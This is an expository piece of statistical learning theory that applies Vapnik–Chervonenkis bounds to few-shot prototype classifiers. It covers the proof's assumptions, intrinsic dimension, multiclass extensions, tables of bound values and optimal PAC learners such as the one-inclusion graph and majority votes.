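Because the bound is so general, it has to hold in the worst case. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, points out that the largest deviations come from classifiers with a true error near 50%, because the variance of a coin toss with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. These classifiers largely determine the bound, although nobody wants to use them.

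Vapnik's book adds that the bound can't be improved much without more information, since some sources produce gaps of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, so only the logarithm could be unnecessary. A technique called chaining removes it, but the constants are so large that Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that one such bound is tighter than Vapnik's only beyond about $10^{335} \times D$ examples.

### The faster rate at zero training error

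A classifier that makes no mistakes on the support set gets a better guarantee. Consider again one classifier chosen in advance, with true error p. The chance that it gets n independent pictures all right is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives $e^{-2np^2}$ for the same event, which is much weaker when p is small. A classifier with a true error of 20% gets twenty pictures in a row right about 1.2% of the time, while Hoeffding's inequality only shows that this probability is at most about 20%. Setting $e^{-pn} = \delta$ gives a true error of at most ln(1/δ)/n, without a square root.

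Variance is again the reason. Training error fluctuates a lot for a coin-flipping classifier, so a low value can be luck, but it hardly fluctuates for a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time. A training error of exactly zero is therefore strong evidence against any true error rate p well above 1/n, as long as the classifier was not chosen because of its training error.

For a whole family, the ghost sample removes that last condition as before. A classifier with zero training error but a high true error probably makes many mistakes on the ghost sample. Since its training error is zero, all $K$ of its mistakes on the pool must have landed in the ghost half. Each had at most an even chance of landing there, given that the ones before it did, so the probability that all of them did is at most $2^{-K}$. This bound falls exponentially in $K$, whereas the exponent in the earlier argument contained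 the square of the gap.

A slightly cruder estimate of this probability leads to a simple formula, which follows from a result of Leboeuf and colleagues when the ghost sample is as large as the support set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family with zero training error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_{true}(h) \le \frac{2\left(D\left(\ln\frac{2n}{D} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}{n}$$

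The bound on the true error now falls roughly as D/n. Using four times as many examples reduces it to a little over a quarter of its previous value, whereas the general bound drops only to a little over half.

The right-hand side is exactly twice the square of Vapnik's general bound, so it is smaller than the general bound only when that bound is below 50 percentage points. This form of the fast rate doesn't help with very few examples.

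People usually call this the realisable case, meaning that some classifier in the family solves the task without error. The bound needs only zero training error, and realisability ensures that a learner that minimises training error will reach it. The prototype classifier may not reach zero training error even on a task that a line solves, and the fast bound then doesn't cover it, as in the cat and dog episode.

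A classifier with a few mistakes falls in between. Write A for the quantity under the square root in the general bound. Vapnik's book gives

$$\text{gap} \le 2A\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{\mathrm{err}_{train}(h)}{A}}\right)$$

for every classifier at once. At zero training error this is 4A, twice the formula above. When the training error is much larger than A, it is close to $2\sqrt{A \cdot \mathrm{err}_{train}(h)}$, so the square root returns as the mistakes accumulate.

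### What the proof assumes

The bound assumes nothing about the learning rule or the shape of the source, but its proof relies on three conditions that an episode may not meet.

- **Independent draws.** Hoeffding's inequality needs them to split the average of a product into a product of averages. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets an exercise on how badly things go without them. One solution is to toss a single fair coin and copy the result n times. Each copy is "mistake" with probability one half, but the observed share of mistakes is always 0% or 100%, however large n is. Ten frames from one video of one cat come close to this.
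- **A family fixed before the data.** The growth function counts the labellings of a family that doesn't change when the support set does. With a frozen embedding, the family is the set of halfspaces on top of it. If somebody used the support pictures to train or select the embedding, the family should include every classifier that this process could have led to.
- **The same source at test time.** The ghost sample stands in for future pictures, and the deal is fair only if both halves come from the same source. This includes the proportions of the classes. If the support set has equal numbers of cats and dogs but nine out of ten later pictures show dogs, the bound concerns an error rate that the user won't experience.

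The bound also requires that the largest gap over an infinite family can be assigned a probability, a condition that Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) examines what the ghost-sample step requires, alongside a computer-checked proof of the theorem that links learnability to finite VC dimension. Halfspaces satisfy the condition because those with rational weights and offsets form a countable family that approximates all the others closely enough.

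## Applying the bound to a few-shot episode

Cao and colleagues applied Vapnik's bound to the prototype classifier and concluded that the number of support examples an episode requires is proportional to its embedding dimension. Most of the derivation is right, but several steps hold only under conditions that real episodes often don't meet.

### The argument

Take two classes, k support pictures of each, and an embedding that no longer changes. Two prototypes make a halfspace, so D = d + 1 if the embeddings span d flat dimensions. Putting n = 2k into Vapnik's form yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

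$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{D\left(\ln\frac{4k}{D} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{2k}}$$

In this formula, k is the number of shots, so entering the total support size instead counts every example twice. The condition 2n ≥ D becomes 4k ≥ D, which requires at least 97 shots for a 384-dimensional embedding.

Proportionality follows by solving for the support size. Fix the gap ε that the user will tolerate, and write r = n/D for the number of support examples per unit of VC dimension. The bound equals ε when

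$$\varepsilon^2 r = \ln(2r) + 1 + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{D}$$

The last term shrinks as D grows, so r approaches a value that depends only on ε (about 840 for a gap of ten percentage points). The support size that makes the bound equal ε is therefore roughly proportional to d + 1.

Cao and colleagues concluded from this that the ideal embedding should have as few dimensions as possible while still allowing a low training error, and that fewer shots should favour fewer dimensions. They hypothesised that a network trained on one-shot episodes would learn a lower-dimensional embedding than one trained on ten-shot episodes.

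The bound doesn't imply this hypothesis, because it requires a fixed embedding and training changes the embedding after every episode. The networks trained for 50,000 episodes on miniImageNet, drawn from the pictures of only 64 classes, so late in training the embedding depended on nearly every picture that appeared in a support set. The evidence for the hypothesis is that the estimated dimension rose with the number of training shots.

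### Exactly k pictures of each class

The proof of the bound treated the support set as n independent draws from a source that produces cats and dogs with equal probability. Ten such draws contain five of each only about 25% of the time, whereas an episode always does by design. In the set-up of Cao and colleagues, the query pictures come from the equal mixture, but the support pictures come from each class separately.

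The proof still works if the ghost sample also contains exactly k cats and k dogs. The expected error on such a sample equals the true error, because the true error weights the two classes equally. The variance of the sample error is at most 1/(4n), so the step from the true error to the ghost error holds. In the swapping step, we pair each support cat with a ghost cat and each support dog with a ghost dog. Because both members of a pair come from the same class, we can toss a coin to decide which one belongs to the support set, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the n tosses. The original inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with its factor of 8, therefore holds for episodes with n = 2k.

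Vapnik's sharper form needs a small correction for episodes. It gains a factor of 2 by shuffling the whole pool, which could produce a support set of seven cats and three dogs, whereas an episode has equal numbers of each. Shuffling within each class gains almost as much, but the variance of the split can exceed that of a full shuffle by up to 50% at one shot, 6% at five and about 1% at twenty. So the formula above isn't quite a theorem for episodes, although its dependence on k and D is right.

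A user who doesn't want to track these constants can apply the bound to each class separately. The k support cats really are independent draws from a single source, the cats. The family of halfspaces still has VC dimension D on that source. If we use Vapnik's form with n = k and allow each class half of the failure probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ every halfspace satisfies, for cats and for dogs,

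$$\text{class gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{D\left(\ln\frac{2k}{D} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}}{k}}$$

The class gap for cats is the share of all cats that the classifier mislabels minus the share of support cats it mislabels. The class gap for dogs is defined the same way. The overall gap is the average of the two, so the same limit applies to it.

This bound is larger than the earlier formula by a factor of at most √2 and requires 2k ≥ D, but it holds for any mixture of classes at test time. If nine out of ten later pictures show dogs, the user weights the training error on dogs by 0.9 and the error on the other class by 0.1, then adds the same bound.

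*A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) bounds the two kinds of error separately for this reason. One of its examples is tumour diagnosis, where missing a cancer is worse than alarming a healthy patient, and the proportion of cancers at a research hospital differs from that in the general population. The paper also shows that the per-class bound remains equally tight when the number of examples from each class is random. The proof fixes the counts, applies the VC inequality, and then averages over the possible counts.

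### An embedding chosen without the support set

The bound also requires the embedding to be independent of the support set. Meta-learning benchmarks meet this requirement by testing on classes that were not in the network's training data.

Using a large pretrained network can undo that separation. tieredImageNet, one of the benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used, is a subset of ImageNet, so an encoder trained on all of ImageNet was trained on an episode's support images, usually with their labels. It may represent those images in a way that makes them easier to classify than new ones. The low training error would then partly reflect this earlier exposure, which the bound doesn't account for.

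Choosing between encoders loosens the bound only slightly by comparison. Suppose a user lists M frozen encoders in advance, tries them all, and keeps the one whose prototypes classify the support set best. Applying the bound to each encoder with failure probability δ/M makes all M bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds ln M to the numerator, or about 2.3 for ten encoders.

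### Fine-tuning and prompting

Many practitioners fine-tune the network on the support set. If they train only a new final layer, the classifier is still a halfspace on a frozen embedding, and D stays at d + 1. If they also update the weights of earlier layers, the family must include every classifier that the updates could produce.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) showed in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that the VC dimension of a transformer, the network behind most current encoders and language models, is at most of order LW log(TW), where L is the depth, W the number of weights and T the length of the input. Some architectures come close to this limit. With 12 layers and 20 million weights, LW is 240 million, compared with D = 385 for halfspaces in 384 dimensions. The theorem covers simplified attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest scores,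 and it allows weights of unlimited precision.

For any architecture, D is also at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct classifiers a computer can represent. If adapting to the support set can change W′ numbers of 32 bits each, this limit is 32W′. For 10,000 numbers, a tiny fraction of those in a modern network, the limit is 320,000.

These limits probably exaggerate what fine-tuning does in practice, because a few small gradient steps from a pretrained starting point can't reach most of the weight settings in the family. But the VC dimension doesn't depend on how likely fine-tuning is to reach a classifier or how near that classifier is to the starting point, so using a smaller D requires a proof that the procedure always stays within some smaller family.

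A language model can use support examples without any change to its weights. The user writes the labelled examples into the prompt, followed by the new input, and the model completes the text with a label. The classifier is the model together with its prompt, so a different support set gives a different classifier. Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed classifier, which has no penalty for choice, therefore does not apply.

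The family therefore contains one classifier for every possible prompt. Suppose each example takes 100 tokens (the units of text that the model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Ten examples make 1,000 tokens, so there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts and D is at most about 16,600. Each additional example lengthens the prompt, so this limit on D grows in proportion to n and the resulting bound on the gap never tightens. The true VC dimension may be far smaller, since a model surely doesn't respond differently to every possible prompt, but nobody can determine it from the architecture.

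The family of prototype classifiers stays small because averaging reduces the support pictures to two points. A prompted model, however, has access to every support example and can often label one correctly by copying its label from the prompt, so its accuracy on those examples is almost no evidence of how well it generalises.

### Which dimension counts

Cao and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension d of the embedding space as the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the embeddings. Under this definition, D = d + 1 is correct. Elsewhere in machine learning, "intrinsic dimension" usually means the number of directions in which the data can vary locally, so a curve has dimension 1 however it bends. The bound fails under this second meaning.

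The moment curve shows why. Each picture has a single number t, and its embedding is

$$\gamma(t) = (t,\ t^2,\ \dots,\ t^d)$$

A halfspace computes

$$w \cdot \gamma(t) + b = b + w_1 t + w_2 t^2 + \dots + w_d t^d$$

which is a polynomial of degree at most d, and the user can choose its coefficients freely. A polynomial of degree d can take any prescribed values at d + 1 distinct points. We can therefore set it to +1 wherever we want the label "cat" and −1 wherever we want "dog", so halfspaces shatter any d + 1 points on this one-dimensional curve. With d = 2 the curve is a parabola. The points at t = −1, 0 and 1 are (−1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), and the halfspace "second coordinate at least ½" labels the outer two "cat" and the middle one "dog". Such translations of polynomial inequalities into halfspaces are a standard tool for computing VC dimensions, as *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets*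 (2017) explains.

On this curve, halfspaces can also memorise a support set in the worst possible way. Let $t_1, \dots, t_k$ be the numbers of the support cats, and consider

$$p(t) = -(t - t_1)^2 (t - t_2)^2 \cdots (t - t_k)^2$$

This polynomial is zero at the support cats and negative everywhere else. Its degree is 2k, so if 2k ≤ d, some halfspace labels only the support cats "cat" and the rest of the curve "dog". *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses the same construction. If t varies continuously, this halfspace has zero training error but mislabels every new cat, so its true error is 50%. In 384 dimensions, such a halfspace exists for any number of shots up to 192, although the data have only one degree of freedom.

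An almost flat curve doesn't lower D either. If we multiply every coordinate of the curve except the first by 0.1, halfspaces still shatter the same points, because making the weights on those coordinates ten times larger undoes the shrinking. D is therefore still 385 in 384 dimensions, even though the first coordinate now carries about 93% of the total variance if t is uniform between −1 and 1.

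Cao and colleagues estimated d by ranking the directions in embedding space by variance and counting how many they needed to reach 90% of the total. On the shrunken curve, this rule gives d = 1 and suggests D = 2. But the discarded directions still contain information, and a halfspace can put arbitrarily large weight on them. So the 90% rule describes the shape of the embeddings but doesn't limit d in the bound.

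Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning*, found the same fragility for classifiers that label everything inside a ball "cat". If the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, the VC dimension depends on the dimension of that subspace rather than that of the surrounding space. But they found four points on an almost flat surface in three dimensions that balls of radius 1 can shatter, whereas balls of any radius cannot shatter four points in a plane. They also proved that no bound on the number of shattered points can depend on the intrinsic dimension alone.

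Projecting the embeddings is one way to make d small so that the theorem still applies. Cao and colleagues' method multiplies each embedding by a matrix computed from the training classes and keeps 60 coordinates, so D is at most 61 and does not need to be estimated. The projection may raise the true error by discarding useful directions, and the bound applies only to the projected classifier.

The support set can't be used to define the projection and so reduce d to 9. Any ten support embeddings lie in a flat subspace of at most nine dimensions, and the prototype classifier ignores every direction outside it. But this subspace changes with the support set, so the family has to include the halfspaces for every possible subspace, and together these make up the full family.

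### What "required" means

The bound gives a sufficient support size, but Cao and colleagues describe it as the required size. Two sources that use 384-dimensional embeddings and five shots show how much the sufficient and required sizes can differ.

Suppose all cat embeddings lie within distance 1 of one centre, all dog embeddings lie within distance 1 of another, and the centres are more than 4 apart. Each prototype is an average of its class's embeddings, so it also lies within distance 1 of its class's centre. A new cat is then at most 2 away from the cat prototype and more than 2 away from the dog prototype, and the reverse holds for a new dog. The classifier therefore never makes a mistake, even with a single example per class, in any number of dimensions.

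Suppose the source produces 385 different images that halfspaces can shatter, each labelled by a coin toss. Some halfspace classifies all of them correctly. But ten labelled images give a learner no information about the labels of the other 375, so its average true error is about 49% whatever method it uses.

A distribution-free bound has to cover every source, including the second one, so it must depend on the dimension. Lower bounds confirm this. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) proved in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* that for any d ≥ 2 and n > d, there is a source on which, with at least constant probability, some halfspace with zero training error has a true error of at least a constant times d ln(n/d)/n. This matches the upper bound for zero training error up to a constant factor.

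Their result concerns the worst halfspace that fits the support set, which a sensible learner may not pick. They note that the best-known learning algorithms avoid the logarithm on realisable tasks, with an error of order (D + ln(1/δ))/n. No algorithm can do better than that order on every source. So "proportional to d" is correct for a learner that must handle any source, but it doesn't describe a particular embedding and pair of classes.

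In experiments by Cao and colleagues, one prototype classifier with embeddings projected to 60 dimensions got about 50% of 5-way miniImageNet queries right from a single example per class, when guessing would get 20%. With 60 dimensions and a constant in the hundreds, the bound gives a support size in the thousands.

### More than two classes

Cao and colleagues stated their VC argument for two classes, but benchmarks mostly use five. With N prototypes, a cat is misclassified when any of the other N − 1 prototypes is closer to it than the cat prototype is. Each comparison defines a halfspace, so five classes give ten pairwise halfspaces, four of which involve the cat prototype.

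The simplest extension adds up the pairwise errors. If each comparison goes wrong for 10% of cats, at most 40% of cats are misclassified in a 5-way episode. In a 20-way episode the same sum is 190%, so the bound is uninformative. Adding up the bounds also multiplies the class gap by N − 1 in an N-way episode.

It is better to count labellings. On a pool of 2k cats, each comparison can produce at most Γ(2k) patterns of mistakes, so N − 1 comparisons together produce at most $\Gamma(2k)^{N-1}$. The proof of *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses the same device. The logarithm of the count is N − 1 times larger than for two classes, and dividing the failure probability among the N classes gives

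$$\text{class gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{(N-1)\,D\left(\ln\frac{2k}{D} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{4N}{\delta}}{k}}$$

for every class at once. For five classes this roughly doubles the bound for two, whereas adding up pairwise bounds would quadruple it. Going through the VC dimension of the combined family would be worse than counting directly. Do and colleagues give a general limit for unions of s sets, 2s log(3s) times the VC dimension of a single set. For s = 4, with the logarithm to base 2, that is a factor of about 29 instead of 4.

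This bound treats the comparisons as unrelated, although the same N prototypes determine all of them. The Natarajan dimension, which Balas Natarajan introduced in 1989, extends the VC dimension to many classes and can take account of this. A family shatters a set of points in Natarajan's sense if we can give each point two different candidate labels such that, whichever of the two we pick for each point, some classifier in the family produces those labels. With only two classes, the candidates must be those two classes, so the definition reduces to ordinary shattering.

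For N prototypes, the Natarajan dimension is at most (N − 1)(d + 1). The classifier gives each class j the score $2c_j \cdot z - \|c_j\|^2$ for an image with embedding z, and picks the class with the highest score. Its choice between candidate labels a and b depends on the difference between their scores, which is linear in the N(d + 1) numbers that describe the classifier. Each point with its two candidate labels therefore corresponds to a vector in N(d + 1) dimensions, and the classifier corresponds to a halfspace through the origin. Only differences between classes matter, which removes d + 1 of these dimensions. Halfspaces through the origin can't shatter more points than there are dimensions, so the bound follows. For N = 2 it is d + 1, as before.

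For a 5-way 5-shot episode on 384 numbers, the Natarajan dimension is at most 1,540 and there are 25 support pictures. More classes bring more support pictures, but they also bring more prototypes. The ratio of the dimension to the total support is

$$\frac{(N-1)(d+1)}{Nk}$$

which is (d + 1)/(2k) for two classes and approaches (d + 1)/k as N grows. Adding classes at a fixed number of shots therefore loosens the guarantee slightly. (Bounds based on the Natarajan dimension also contain a factor that grows with the logarithm of N.)

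Few-shot papers sometimes treat the total support as the sample size for one fixed problem. Mohsin and Abdulrashid (2025), in *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging*, state that the expected generalisation error in an N-way K-shot episode scales as 1/√m, with m = NK. With five shots per class, that would make the gap for a 100-way episode about seven times smaller than for a 2-way episode. The rate holds if the capacity of the family stays the same as m grows, which is not the case when each new class adds a prototype.

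The total Nk is the right sample size only for estimating the error averaged over all classes of a classifier chosen in advance. Even for such a classifier, the error on a single class is estimated from only k examples. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, the observed error rate on cats comes from five photographs, so it can only be a multiple of 20%, and its standard deviation can be as high as 22 percentage points. The 20 pictures of other animals show how often the classifier mistakes them for cats, but not how often it fails to recognise a cat. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) generalises this point by showing that the expected number of examples in each class controls the deviations, so a large total can't make up for a class with few examples.

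## What the bound guarantees at one to twenty examples per class

For two classes, δ = 0.05, D = 3 and five shots, the numerator of the previous section's formula in terms of shots is 3 × (ln(20/3) + 1) + ln 80, or about 13.07. Dividing by 2k = 10 and taking the square root gives 1.14, a gap of 114 percentage points.

The table repeats this for three embeddings. D = 3 is for embeddings of two numbers, as in the made-up cats and dogs example. D = 61 is for the 60-number projection that Cao and colleagues used, and D = 385 is for an encoder that outputs 384 numbers.

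| Shots per class k | D = 3 | D = 61 | D = 385 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 5 | 114 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 20 | 66 | 143 | does not apply |
| 100 | 33 | 95 | 142 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| Shots needed for a gap of 50 points | 39 | about 575 | about 3,560 |
| Shots needed for a gap of 10 points | about 1,510 | about 26,000 | about 162,500 |

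Error cannot exceed 100%, so a bound of more than 100 points on the gap gives no information. Up to twenty shots, the only entry below 100 is the 66 for D = 3. Even with no training errors, that allows a true error of 66%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Even a line in the plane with no training errors needs 39 shots per class before the bound on its true error falls below 50%.

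Small refinements don't tighten the bound much. Using the exact number of labellings that lines can give twenty pictures, 382, lowers the 114 points at five shots to 102. Accepting a 50% chance that the guarantee fails, instead of 5%, lowers the 114 to 104. Even without the term that contains D, ln(4/δ) alone leaves 66 points at five shots and 33 at twenty. The version that holds rigorously for episodes bounds cats and dogs separately and is larger, at 89 points for D = 3 and twenty shots.

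### Fewer than D/4 shots

The formula doesn't apply when 4k is below D, although it can still give a plausible number. For example, with D = 61 and six shots it gives 84 points, which is wrong.

To see this, return to the moment curve, where each picture has one number t and its embedding is $(t, t^2, \dots, t^{60})$. Suppose t varies continuously, cats have negative t and dogs have positive t. The sign of the first coordinate solves this task perfectly. Halfspaces on the curve are polynomials in t of degree up to 60, with "cat" wherever the polynomial is at least zero. Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the support cats and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ the support dogs, and take a tiny positive number η:

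$$q(t) = t\,\prod_{i=1}^{k}(t - a_i)^2\,\prod_{j=1}^{k}\bigl((t - b_j)^2 - \eta\bigr)$$

At each support cat q is zero, so the label is "cat", and at every other cat q is negative, so the label is "dog". At each support dog one factor equals −η, which makes q negative and the label correct. At dogs outside the tiny intervals around the support dogs, q is positive, so the label is "cat". This halfspace makes no training errors but mislabels practically every new picture, so the gap between its training error and true error can be made as close to 100 percentage points as we like.

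The polynomial has degree 4k + 1, which is 25 at six shots. The construction works for every support set when 4k + 1 is at most d, so it covers up to 14 shots with 60 numbers and up to 95 with 384. The condition 4k ≥ D is therefore hardly an artefact of the proof. Below about D/4 shots, any valid bound on the gap of all halfspaces at once must be at least 100 points, even for sources as easy as this one, because it has to allow for q, which no sensible learner would pick.

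### Is the bound loose, or is the task hard?

A sensible learner may do far better than the worst halfspace, so we also need to know how well the best possible learner can do.

The previous section's source of 385 images with coin-toss labels generalises to any D pictures that the family shatters, all equally likely. After n independent draws, a new picture is absent from the support set with probability $(1 - 1/D)^n$, and then any learner gets it wrong half the time. Every learner's expected error is therefore at least

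$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\right)^n$$

This is an average over the coin tosses, so for each learner there is at least one labelling on which it does this badly, although some classifier in the family gets that labelling exactly right. Theorists call such results no-free-lunch theorems.

For D = 61, the limit is 48% at one shot, 42% at five and 26% at twenty. For D = 385, it is still 45% at twenty shots. These figures assume independent draws. For an episode with exactly k pictures of each class, we can arrange 60 of the pictures in 30 pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair is the cat. Seeing one member reveals the label of the other, so the limit at five shots falls to 36%.

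A PAC guarantee limits the expected error to ε + δ. So with D = 61 and ten independent examples, no learner can guarantee an error below about 37% with 95% confidence for every source. Sharper constants can't lower this limit, because the task itself is hard at these dimensions when the source can be anything. A better guarantee has to assume something about the data, as the bounds based on the geometry of the embeddings do.

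For D = 3 the same formula gives an error of only 0.9% at ten examples, so it doesn't explain the 114. An uneven source is harder. Suppose one of the three pictures is common and the other two are rare, with probability p each. The probability that a new picture is a rare one missing from the support set is $2p(1-p)^n$, and the learner gets half of those wrong. The error is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is 3.5% at ten examples and 0.9% at forty.

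### The one-inclusion graph

In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a learning method whose expected error is at most D/(n + 1) on any realisable task. For D = 3, this bound is 27% at ten examples and 7% at forty. The description of the method and its proof below follows *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017).

If we ignore the known labels, lines can label the ten support pictures and the new picture in at most 112 ways. The one-inclusion graph has a dot for each of these labellings and connects two dots if their labellings differ on exactly one picture. Each connection then becomes an arrow, with directions chosen so that no dot has more than D outgoing arrows.

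One or two of the dots match the ten support labels. If only one matches, the learner gives the new picture the label from that dot. If two match, they differ only on the new picture, so an arrow joins them, and the learner uses the label from the dot at the arrow's head.

Because the task is realisable, one of the dots is the true labelling. The learner makes a mistake only when the arrow for the new picture leaves that dot, and at most three arrows leave it. The eleven pictures are independent draws from one source, so each is equally likely to be the one without a label, and the chance of a mistake is at most 3/11.

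It remains to show that such arrows exist. As *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) notes, the essential fact is that every part of the graph has at most D times as many connections as dots. We can prove it with the kind of splitting that gave Pajor's result. Remove one picture x. Let A be the set of labellings of the remaining pictures, and let B be those members of A that allow either label for x. The original graph has |A| + |B| dots. It has |B| connections that change the label of x, and every other connection comes from one in A, which counts twice only if both its ends are in B. Any set that B shatters, the family shatters with x added, so B has VC dimension at most D − 1. By induction on the number of pictures, the number of connections is at most

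$$D|A| + (D-1)|B| + |B| = D\,(|A| + |B|)$$

By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, we can then assign each connection to one of its two ends so that no dot receives more than D of them. We then point each arrow away from the dot that received it.

The guarantee applies only to tasks that a halfspace can solve and to examples drawn independently. If the support set instead contains exactly k pictures of each class, a new cat is interchangeable only with the k support cats, so the same argument gives a bound of D/(k + 1), which is 50% at five shots and 14% at twenty.

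It also concerns the task average, whereas the hospital in the first section needed to know the episode error. Markov's inequality converts an expected error of 27% into a 95% guarantee of 545%, which is useless. Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the method nevertheless has an optimal high-probability guarantee. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) refutes this with a bad choice of arrows that still respects the limit on outgoing arrows. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) repairs the method by taking a majority vote of predictors, the first built from the first quarter of the examples and each later one from one more example, up to n − 1. With high probability, the error of this vote is of the optimal order.

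### Counting exactly at ten examples

The average error across tasks can be small even when a 95% guarantee must be large. Suppose two halfspaces agree on one picture and disagree on another, and the source produces the disputed picture just under 26% of the time and the agreed one otherwise. Ten draws miss the disputed picture in 5% of support sets. A deterministic learner will then mislabel that picture if one of the two halfspaces is the correct one, giving a true error of about 26%. So no 95% guarantee that covers every source can be lower than about 26% at ten examples, or 7% at forty, even for realisable tasks with very small D. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, attributes a slightly weaker form of this limit to Blumer and colleagues (1989).

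Vapnik's formula gives a bound far above 26%, and much of the gap comes from approximations in its proof. Leboeuf and colleagues removed most of these by counting exactly how the mistakes can be divided between the support set and the ghost sample, instead of using Hoeffding's inequality, and by letting the ghost sample be larger than the support set. When the training error is low, a ghost sample about four times the size of the support set works well.

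With D = 3, ten support pictures and no training errors, the calculation is short. Take a ghost sample of 36 pictures, so the pool has 46. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the family can label the pool in at most 16,262 ways. If a labelling makes 31 mistakes on the pool, the chance that a random deal puts none of them in the support set is

$$\binom{15}{10}\Big/\binom{46}{10} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}357{,}000}$$

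Multiplying by 16,262 for the choice of labelling and by 4 for the ghost step gives 4.8%. The factor of 4 is needed because the ghost error reaches the true error at least a quarter of the time. So with 95% confidence, every halfspace without training errors has a true error of at most 30/36, or 83%.

At forty examples the same method gives about 41%, compared with 66% from Vapnik's formula. This is the first guarantee in the few-shot range that beats guessing, though only for embeddings of two numbers and a classifier with a clean training record. The prototype classifier in the cat and dog example made one mistake in ten, and its guarantee is 91%. (These figures assume independent draws, because the proof shuffles the whole pool.)

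The gain is larger for bigger families. For D = 50 and no training errors, Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that their bound drops below 100% at about 54 examples and below 50% at about 400. The best earlier bound they tested, by Olivier Catoni, needs about 750 examples to drop below 50%, and it isn't valid when its value is above 50%.

### Optimal learners and their constants

Much of the theory since the 1990s has concentrated on the bound's logarithmic factor in n. The optimal order on realisable tasks, (D + ln(1/δ))/n, does not have this factor, but for more than twenty years nobody could prove that some learner reaches that order with high probability for every family.

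Removing the logarithm from the bound gains little at few-shot sample sizes. For D = 3 and n = 10, the factor ln(2n/D) + 1 is 2.9, so a proof that removes the logarithm but introduces a constant much larger than 3 gives a worse guarantee.

Hanneke solved the problem with a majority vote among classifiers trained to zero error on overlapping subsets of the support set. The procedure splits the examples into four parts and recurses on one part three times, each time adding a different two of the other three parts to the training data. With ten examples, this produces nine training sets of seven examples each.

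The vote helps because each group of classifiers leaves out one part of the training data, and the other two groups train on it. If a group often makes mistakes, the part it left out probably contains many examples of the kind it gets wrong. The other classifiers fit those examples correctly, so they rarely make the same mistakes. The vote is wrong only when classifiers from different groups are wrong on the same example.

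The guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{err}_{true} \le \frac{1800}{n+1}\left(D + \ln\frac{18}{\delta}\right)$$

For D = 3 and ten examples, Hanneke's bound on the error rate is about 1,450. The classical bound for any classifier without training errors, with the constants of Blumer and colleagues, is 3.6. Neither is informative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For D = 3, Hanneke's bound is smaller than the classical bound only beyond roughly $10^{800}$ examples.

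Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, later proved that a simpler learner, bagging, also achieves the optimal order. Bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, draws random samples from the support set with replacement, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. With ten examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 108 samples. One step of the proof requires a constant of at least $10^{16}$, and later steps multiply it by 2,000 and by 76. Larsen calls the constant "rather ridiculous" and believes the true one for bagging is quite good, but says proving this would take a different strategy.

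An even simpler method splits the support set into three equal blocks, fits a classifier to each with no training errors, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the classifiers are wrong, and the classifiers are independent because the blocks don't overlap. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that the expected error of the vote has the optimal order, which a single such classifier can't always achieve. They conjectured that the error also has the optimal order with high probability, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved this with a constant of $10^7$. With nine support pictures, each block has three. If those three pictures form a triangle in the plane, a line can fit any labels on them, so a perfect fit to one block is no evidence that the classifier is accurate.

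Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, used a different method to reach the optimal order for the expected error. They measure how much a classifier's mistakes on a pool of 2n examples reveal about which n it trained on. A classifier whose mistakes reveal little generalises well. Their learner shuffles the examples, trains on five separate pieces and takes a majority vote. Its expected error is at most 5,770 times the expected error of the underlying method on a fifth of the data. This result answers the open question of whether this kind of analysis can recover the optimal order.

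The table gives the number of independent examples at which each guarantee first drops below 100% for D = 3. Guarantees that have a confidence level use δ = 0.05.

| Learner | What the guarantee covers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-inclusion graph | expected error | 3 |
| Any classifier without training errors, classical bound | 95% of support sets | 50 |
| Hanneke's vote | 95% of support sets | about 16,000 |
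| Vote of three | 95% of support sets | about 60 million |
| Bagging | 95% of support sets | about $10^{22}$ |
| Vote of five, built on the one-inclusion graph | expected error | about 87,000 |

These numbers mean that the theorems don't apply usefully to ten pictures, but that isn't evidence that bagging or a vote of three works badly there. None of the voting guarantees covers the prototype classifier, because it can make training errors.

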